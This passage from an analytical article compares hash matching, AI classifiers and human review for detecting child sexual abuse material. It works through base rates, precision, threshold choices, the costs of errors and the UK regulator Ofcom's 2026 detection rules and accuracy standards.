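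The base rate also affects what a score means. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of abusive and harmless images, and a score of 0.9 correctly means a 90% chance of abuse in that mixture. The score raises the odds of abuse from even to 9 to 1. On a service where one image in 100,000 is abusive, the same score raises the odds to only about 9 in 100,000, so the chance that the image is abusive is roughly one in 11,000, not 90%.

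A base rate of one in 100,000 is an assumption, but some evidence supports the scale. Thorn's *2025 impact report* says that Thorn's customers processed 415.3 billion files in 2025 and found 5,303,413 suspected CSAM files, or about 1.3 per 100,000. The true base rate could be lower, because some of those files may have been harmless, or higher, because the tools must have missed some CSAM.

Thorn's figures also suggest that 0.1% may overstate a deployed system's false-positive rate. If the 5.3 million include everything the tools flagged, the rate would be only 0.0013% even if every flag was wrong. But that total may leave out flags that reviewers rejected, and many of the files may have gone through hash matching alone.

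fal's 72% fits this arithmetic only under particular conditions. At a base rate of one in 100,000 and a recall of 85%, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless image in 300,000. If its false-positive rate were 0.1%, about one image in 330 would have to be abusive. The high-confidence threshold probably produced few false positives, and fal's images may also have included an unusual amount of abuse material.

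### Whether classifiers make more mistakes than hash matching

The precision formula applies equally to a hash matcher, with *f* as its false-match rate per image. Even so, people often treat hash matching as the accurate method and classifiers as the error-prone one, as Farid did in his 2019 testimony.

The next table compares four cases at a base rate of one in 100,000. The two classifiers are hypothetical. The PhotoDNA rows are based on its results on celebrity faces with a million-entry list, and on the assumption that 28% of the prohibited images are new, so PhotoDNA cannot match them.

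| Tool and setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier from the illustration | 85% | 0.1% | 0.84% |
| Classifier with a stricter threshold | 50% | 0.001% | 33% |
| PhotoDNA, looser threshold | 59% | 0.16% | 0.37% |
| PhotoDNA, stricter threshold | 55% | 0.005% | 10% |

Either method can perform better, depending on the threshold. At its looser threshold, PhotoDNA has lower recall and produces more false flags than the first classifier. Ordinary photographs would probably produce fewer false matches than celebrity portraits, but a loose threshold can be just as damaging in practice, since only 0.4% of the matches in Amazon's scan of training data were correct.

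Cryptographic hashes almost never match different files, and perceptual hashes probably rarely match different pictures when the threshold is strict and the list is moderately sized. It is usually clear whether one picture is a copy of another, so an operator can require very close fingerprints and still catch many copies. A classifier has to separate abuse images from lawful ones, and that line is less clear, especially when the person's age is in doubt. No threshold can remove that difficulty.

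A longer hash list can narrow the difference, because it raises the false-match rate of hash matching but doesn't affect a classifier's false-positive rate. If the list had 12 million entries instead of one million, PhotoDNA's false-match rate at the stricter threshold would rise from 0.005% to about 0.06%, not far below the 0.1% in the classifier example.

Companies may also see lower precision figures for classifiers because they run them after hash matching. If hash matching has already removed 68% of the prohibited images, the base rate among the remaining images falls to about one in 310,000. The precision of the classifier in the illustration then drops from 0.84% to 0.27%, although the classifier has not changed. Comparing its precision with the hash matcher's would be unfair unless both had screened the same images.

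### How the two methods compare

False flags are easier to trace with hash matching than with a classifier. Each match points to an entry on the list, which the list's keeper can check and remove if it is wrong. Because a classifier's score can't be traced to an entry in this way, a developer who discovers a recurring mistake may have to retrain the network. AiSeek reports OpenAI's warning that a score alone cannot establish that an image shows abuse, and that experts need to review it.

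People can evade classifiers too, by altering an image until its score falls below the threshold.

| | Hash matching | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| New material | Cannot recognise it until someone lists it | Can recognise it, but recall varies with the kind of image |
| False flags | Almost none with cryptographic hashes; with perceptual hashes, more as the threshold loosens or the list grows | More as the threshold loosens; list length has no effect |
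| Missed items | Everything unlisted, and copies outside the threshold | Images that score too low, especially kinds that were rare in training |
| Bias | Depends on whose abuse people find, report and confirm; some kinds of picture, such as portraits, match falsely more often | OpenAI's missed 38.7% of abuse images tagged as Black and 9.7 to 15.5% of others; other developers publish no comparable figures |
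| Explainability | A match leads to a specific listed item | A score gives reviewers no listed item to check |
| Manipulation | Open to evasion and forced matches | Open to evasion |

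## Choosing thresholds and combining hash lists, classifiers and human review

A match that justifies deleting a picture from a training set may be far too weak to justify reporting the person who posted it. How sure an operator needs to be depends on how the harm of acting on a harmless file compares with the harm of leaving a prohibited one alone.

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged file is prohibited, *F* the harm of acting on a harmless file, and *M* the harm prevented by acting on a prohibited one. Acting does more good than harm if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, so *p* must exceed *F* / (*F* + *M*). Someone who would block 20 harmless pictures to stop one prohibited picture needs *p* above 1/21, or about 5%. Someone who would accept only one wrongful suspension for every 20 correct ones needs *p* above 20/21, or about 95%.

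The table below uses those two ratios for blocking and suspending. For deletion, the limit is 1,000 harmless files deleted per prohibited one, and for reporting, it is one wrongful report per 200 correct ones. These ratios are value judgements, and other people would choose differently. The matches are those from PhotoDNA in the earlier comparison with classifiers, with a base rate of one prohibited image in 100,000. Each reviewer is assumed to confirm 95% of prohibited images and to mistakenly confirm one harmless image in 1,000.

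| Evidence | Share of flags that are correct | Delete from training set (0.1%) | Block (5%) | Suspend (95%) | Report (99.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match at looser threshold | 0.37% | Yes | No | No | No |
| Match at stricter threshold | 10% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Looser match, one reviewer | 78% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stricter match, one reviewer | 99% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stricter match, two reviewers | Over 99.9% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

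The match threshold affects how reliable human review is. When the same reviewer confirms an image as prohibited, they are right 99% of the time with a stricter threshold but only 78% of the time with a looser one, because the looser threshold sends them about 270 harmless images for every prohibited one. Adding a second reviewer brings the full benefit only if the two judge independently, and requiring both to agree lowers the share of prohibited images confirmed from 95% to 90%.

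The reviewers' error rate is a guess, but Amazon's scan of training data limits how high it could be. Reviewers there confirmed 0.4% of all flags, so they wrongly confirmed at most about one in 250 of the harmless files flagged.

### What mistakes cost, and who pays

A developer loses almost nothing by deleting a harmless picture from a training set, and the photographer won't notice. If the filter misses an abuse image, the child in it is harmed. A loose threshold with no review of individual files is therefore reasonable. The developer should still check that the filter isn't deleting too many portraits, which are prone to false matches.

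To avoid retractions like Amazon's, a developer could delete every match within the looser threshold from the training set, have people check only the matches within the stricter one, and report those they confirm. The developer would then delete some real abuse images without reporting them.

Wrongly blocking an output does the user little harm, but a prohibited output that gets through can't be recalled once the user has saved it, and the person it depicts may suffer for years. There is no time for human review while the user waits, so the service has to block automatically and fairly readily. It has to rely mostly on a classifier because few outputs match a hash list. Repeated blocks are weak evidence against a user, however, since a harmless subject that triggers the filter once will probably do so again. The responses OpenAI suggests to developers include filtering the content, sending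 it for human review, slowing down repeated misuse and acting on the account.

An innocent user who is suspended can lose years of messages and photographs, but leaving an offender's account open puts other users, including children, at risk. A strict match confirmed by one reviewer seems a sensible minimum for suspension, perhaps with a temporary restriction on sharing during the review. Even a correct match may not show who is at fault. Ofcom's latest rules tell platforms to permanently ban adults who share CSAM. In *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, Martin (2026) reports exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images. Without such exceptions, someone could get an enemy banned by sending them abuse material.

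A false report can lead police to investigate an innocent person and take up the time of analysts who could be looking for a child in danger. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports containing 62.9 million files in 2024, according to the Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study*. If 1% of those files were false matches, checking them at five seconds each would take about 870 hours. Ofcom tells providers to consider the importance of minimising false reports to the police both when they set the threshold and when they decide how much to review.

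One could argue for reporting on weaker evidence than the table suggests, because a report starts an inquiry without deciding its outcome, and a missed report may leave a child with an abuser. Waiting for a second opinion would be hard to defend when a reviewer sees signs of immediate danger. This argument depends on the report including the file, its source and the reason for suspicion, so that the next person can check it.

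### A combined system, step by step

Suppose a service receives 100 million images, of which 1,000 are prohibited. As in the earlier examples, 720 are copies of listed items and 280 are new. Suppose also that half the copies are exact. The service runs cryptographic hashes first, then PhotoDNA at its stricter threshold, then the stricter of the two hypothetical classifiers compared earlier. That classifier catches 50% of prohibited images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 100,000. One person reviews every flagged image except the exact matches.

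| Step | Prohibited images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Prohibited images still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hashes | 360 | 0 | 640 |
| Perceptual hashes | 187 more | 5,100 | 453 |
| Classifier | 227 more | 1,000 more | 226 |
| After human review | 753 confirmed or matched exactly | 6 wrongly confirmed | 247 |

Exact hash matching comes first because it takes little compute and is reliable, but it can't correct a mistake on the list, and nobody in this system looks at the matches. A mistaken entry causes the same error every time it matches, so the operator could have someone open the first file that matches each entry. If the 360 matches came from 40 entries, 40 checks would be enough. Ofcom already expects something similar for intimate images when nobody has verified the hash, and for perceptual hashes it expects a new check whenever the provider changes the configuration.

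In this example, perceptual hashes recover 187 of the altered copies and add nearly all the false matches. The other 173 altered copies and everything new pass through to the classifier, which catches some of what the list misses but adds its own mistakes. If the classifier recognises some groups of children less well, as OpenAI's does, images of those children will make up a larger share of what remains.

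The reviewer then sorts 414 prohibited images from 6,100 harmless ones, which takes about nine hours at five seconds per image. Review removes almost all the false flags, but it can't recover images that the earlier steps missed, because they never reach the queue. In this example, the reviewer also wrongly marks 21 prohibited images as harmless.

With more review hours available, the operator could loosen either threshold. Loosening the classifier would find about 158 more prohibited images and flag 99,000 more harmless ones, roughly 620 for each extra find. Loosening PhotoDNA would find only 45 more copies and flag about 155,000 more harmless images, more than 3,400 for each extra find. On these figures, the extra hours are better spent on the classifier. But loosening PhotoDNA would be the better choice if ordinary photographs produced a tenth as many false matches as celebrity portraits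 do, so the operator would need to measure both tools on its own traffic to decide.

The service reports 759 images, six of them wrongly. NCMEC's analysts give those another check, provided the reports include the files.

Finally, adding confirmed finds to the hash list reduces how often people have to review the same material, as the Integrity Institute notes. In the example, about 133 of the confirmed images are new. Once they are listed, exact copies no longer need a classifier or a reviewer.

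The same step can spread mistakes. If the six wrongly confirmed pictures also went onto a shared list, every company using it would start flagging copies of them, and exact copies might bypass review. One person's decision may be enough to remove a file but not to list it. Ofcom allows a provider to add CSAM hashes from its own moderators if it has arrangements to verify the material and remove mistaken entries. Even correct additions lengthen the list, which slightly increases the reviewers' work.

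### How much people should review

The UK government presents the lack of human review as an advantage. After a match, a platform can remove content "without anyone having to see it first" (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material*, 2026). This spares moderators from viewing disturbing images and victims from being seen by another stranger. It also means nobody will notice a false match unless the user complains.

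Under Ofcom's CSAM code, moderators should review "an appropriate proportion" of detected content. The amount should depend on the technology's accuracy, and moderators should prioritise content that is more likely to be a false match. For intimate images, Ofcom allows a provider with enough confidence in its tool to treat a match as illegal content and take it down. Otherwise, the match is only a reason to suspect the content and review it.

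Moderators can estimate how many of a system's matches are wrong by reviewing a random sample. If they check 300 matches and find no mistakes, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all matches are wrong. Sampling doesn't help somebody whose wrongly matched photograph wasn't in the sample, which is one reason it suits takedowns better than suspensions or reports. Providers must record how many false positives their moderators find, but if moderators start with the most doubtful matches, those records will overstate the overall error rate. The operator then needs a separate random sample to get a reliable figure.

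Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, point out that subjective judgement and bias can lead both reviewers and the auditors who check them to make mistakes, and propose statistical methods for finding these errors. An appeal gives the operator another chance to find them, but only if the user knows what happened and is willing to ask for another review of a suspected abuse image.

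With the looser threshold in the example, reviewers would open about 180 harmless pictures for each prohibited one, up from about 15. Most of the extra work would be looking at other people's private photographs, and reviewers who dismiss almost every flag may become careless. OpenAI advises companies to use review tools that limit unnecessary exposure and to provide training and a well-being programme. Those measures cost money, so small companies in particular have a reason to avoid a threshold that produces more flags than they can handle.

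### Ofcom's November 2026 rules and the case for a base layer

In a guide published by Global Child Exploitation Policy, NCMEC urges platforms to adopt cryptographic hashing, perceptual hashing and image classification as minimum measures. It accepts that no single solution is perfect and that some human review is needed.

UK regulation is moving the same way. On 16 November 2026, the online safety minister, Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, told Parliament that he was laying amendments to four of Ofcom's codes and an entirely new code. Until now, Ofcom's hash-matching measure for CSAM has covered three groups:

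- services at high risk of image-based CSAM with more than 700,000 monthly UK users
- file-storage and file-sharing services at high risk, whatever their size
- large services at medium or high risk

The amendments extend hash matching to pornography services that host users' content. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, platforms will also have to use it against terrorist material. A match with such material is weaker evidence of illegality, because a news report may contain the same clip as a propaganda video.

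The new code goes beyond hash lists by requiring large platforms to look for previously unidentified CSAM, although only in content that users share publicly, Martin reports. If Parliament approves the rules, they will take effect in February 2027. Ofcom dropped a parallel plan for automatic fraud detection because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect CSAM images.

The best argument for this approach is that adding ordinary matching to a service that has none can do far more good than improving it on a service that already has it. ROOST notes that a small group of companies files the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. In the combined example, a service with no matching would find 547 of the 1,000 prohibited images by adopting exact hashes and PhotoDNA's stricter threshold, and only 45 more by then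 loosening the threshold.

Once an image is on a widely used list, many companies can stop its circulation without the victim having to find each copy. Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, welcomed the new rules, calling hash matching "tried and trusted" and a lifeline for victims whose images people are still sharing.

Companies have long used hash matching to find abuse material at scale, but that doesn't show how often the method is wrong. Enforcement doesn't necessarily produce that evidence either. Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services* describes how Pixeldrain's provider adopted perceptual hash matching and reassessed its risks after Ofcom found its earlier measures inadequate. Ofcom then took no further action. The service is presumably safer, but there is still no public error rate for its hash matching.

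### The case against scanning at very large scale

Cryptographers such as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider current perceptual hashes unsuited to scanning at very large scale because of the false matches they measured on celebrity faces. Human review can catch most of these errors, but reviewers then see private pictures of people nobody suspected.

Evasion strengthens this objection. A determined offender can alter an image or move to a service that doesn't scan, while ordinary users do neither and still risk false matches. Over time, the people most worth catching may become the least likely to match. Supporters can fairly reply that many offenders are careless and that companies still find large numbers of known images. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many copies on real services have been deliberately altered.

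As Martin explains, security researchers and privacy campaigners also argue that scanning people's own devices breaks the promise of encryption, while supporters consider it the only way to find abuse material sent through end-to-end encrypted services. More accurate hashes wouldn't resolve the objection about encryption. Ofcom decided in November that it has no power to regulate devices, but it left open the possibility of ordering a company to use accredited software, including on private messages, under a separate part of the Online Safety Act.

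Ofcom's revised guidance lets platforms judge a whole encrypted group chat by its profile picture, its description or coded terms backed by a police report. This avoids scanning messages, but a mistake could affect every member, including those who never posted. Ofcom acknowledged that such enforcement could interfere significantly with users' privacy.

### The case for published tests first

Researchers who want tests published before companies rely on either tool argue that nobody can choose a sensible threshold without knowing the error rates. The call for model cards is one form of this argument. *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online*, from the children's rights organisation CRIN, similarly argues that people can assess the effects of tools for detecting unknown material only if they know the tools' precision, recall and false-positive rate.

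A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge a detection tool. CRIN cites the European Commission's statement that Microsoft had reported 88% accuracy for a tool that detects grooming in conversations. But if one conversation in 1,000 involved grooming, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate and miss every case.

Ofcom considered requiring independent tests for tools that it might order companies to use, and its *Annexes 11–14* listed measurements for which such tests could set benchmark thresholds. In May 2026, Ofcom chose an audit of developers' own evidence over mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

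In the draft audit set out in Ofcom's *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026), assessors give each answer 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, or 0 points. They add up the points for each objective and convert the total to a score out of 100. The objective on performance measurements requires at least 80, and every other objective at least 40. If the performance objective had five questions, four answers with 5 points and one with 0 would pass with 20 out of 25, or 80, while three answers with 5 points and two with 1 would fail with 17 out of 25, or 68.

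The objectives belong to four principles: technical performance (*T*), fairness (*F*), robustness (*R*) and maintainability (*M*). A tool needs at least 60 on each principle and at least 60 overall, where

overall score = 0.3*T* + 0.3*F* + 0.3*R* + 0.1*M*

The overall requirement is redundant, because a weighted average of four scores that are each at least 60 can't be below 60. More importantly, the draft sets no maximum false-positive rate. Developers must measure the rate and show that the tool suits its intended setting, but two accredited tools could have very different error rates. The objective on resisting attacks requires only 40 out of 100, as long as the robustness principle as a whole reaches 60.

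This design is defensible because a fixed limit might be too strict for a tool that only prioritises files for review and too lenient for one that triggers suspensions. Testing every tool on real CSAM would also require a secure test set and legal permission to use it. But outsiders can learn little from an audit of developers' evidence unless somebody publishes the results. The government published the final standards on 4 September 2026 in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool. The standards apply to technology that Ofcom might order a company to use. Companies that adopt hash matching under the ordinary codes don't need an accredited tool.

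Waiting for perfect tests would also do harm, because known images would keep circulating in the meantime. ROOST, which campaigns for model cards, already offers hash matching and classifiers through its review software, and it displays a model card for every outside tool even if the card's fields are empty. It also warns that stricter rules without better tools could leave only established companies able to comply. Using a tool for low-stakes decisions while testing it for serious ones would address much of the researchers' concern.

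### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable costs

Companies and list keepers could help settle some of these disputes by publishing how often strict matches on ordinary uploads are false, how many copies of listed abuse images their tools miss, and how often reviewers wrongly confirm a match on a harmless picture. If false matches were a hundredth as common on ordinary photographs as on celebrity portraits, the cryptographers' case against scanning on servers would be much weaker. Removal without review would be hard to defend for anything except exact matches if false matches were equally common on both.

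Even with better figures, people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether to run the system. In the combined example, a reviewer opens 6,100 harmless pictures and finds 414 prohibited ones, or about 15 harmless pictures for each abuse image found. A child-protection charity may consider that acceptable. A privacy campaigner may object that people who did nothing wrong had their photographs inspected, and would still object if the ratio were five to one.

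The conflict is most serious for private messages and less serious for public posts, which strangers can already see. It nearly disappears when a developer only deletes matches from training data gathered from the public web, because a false match there doesn't expose private messages or cause anyone to lose an account.
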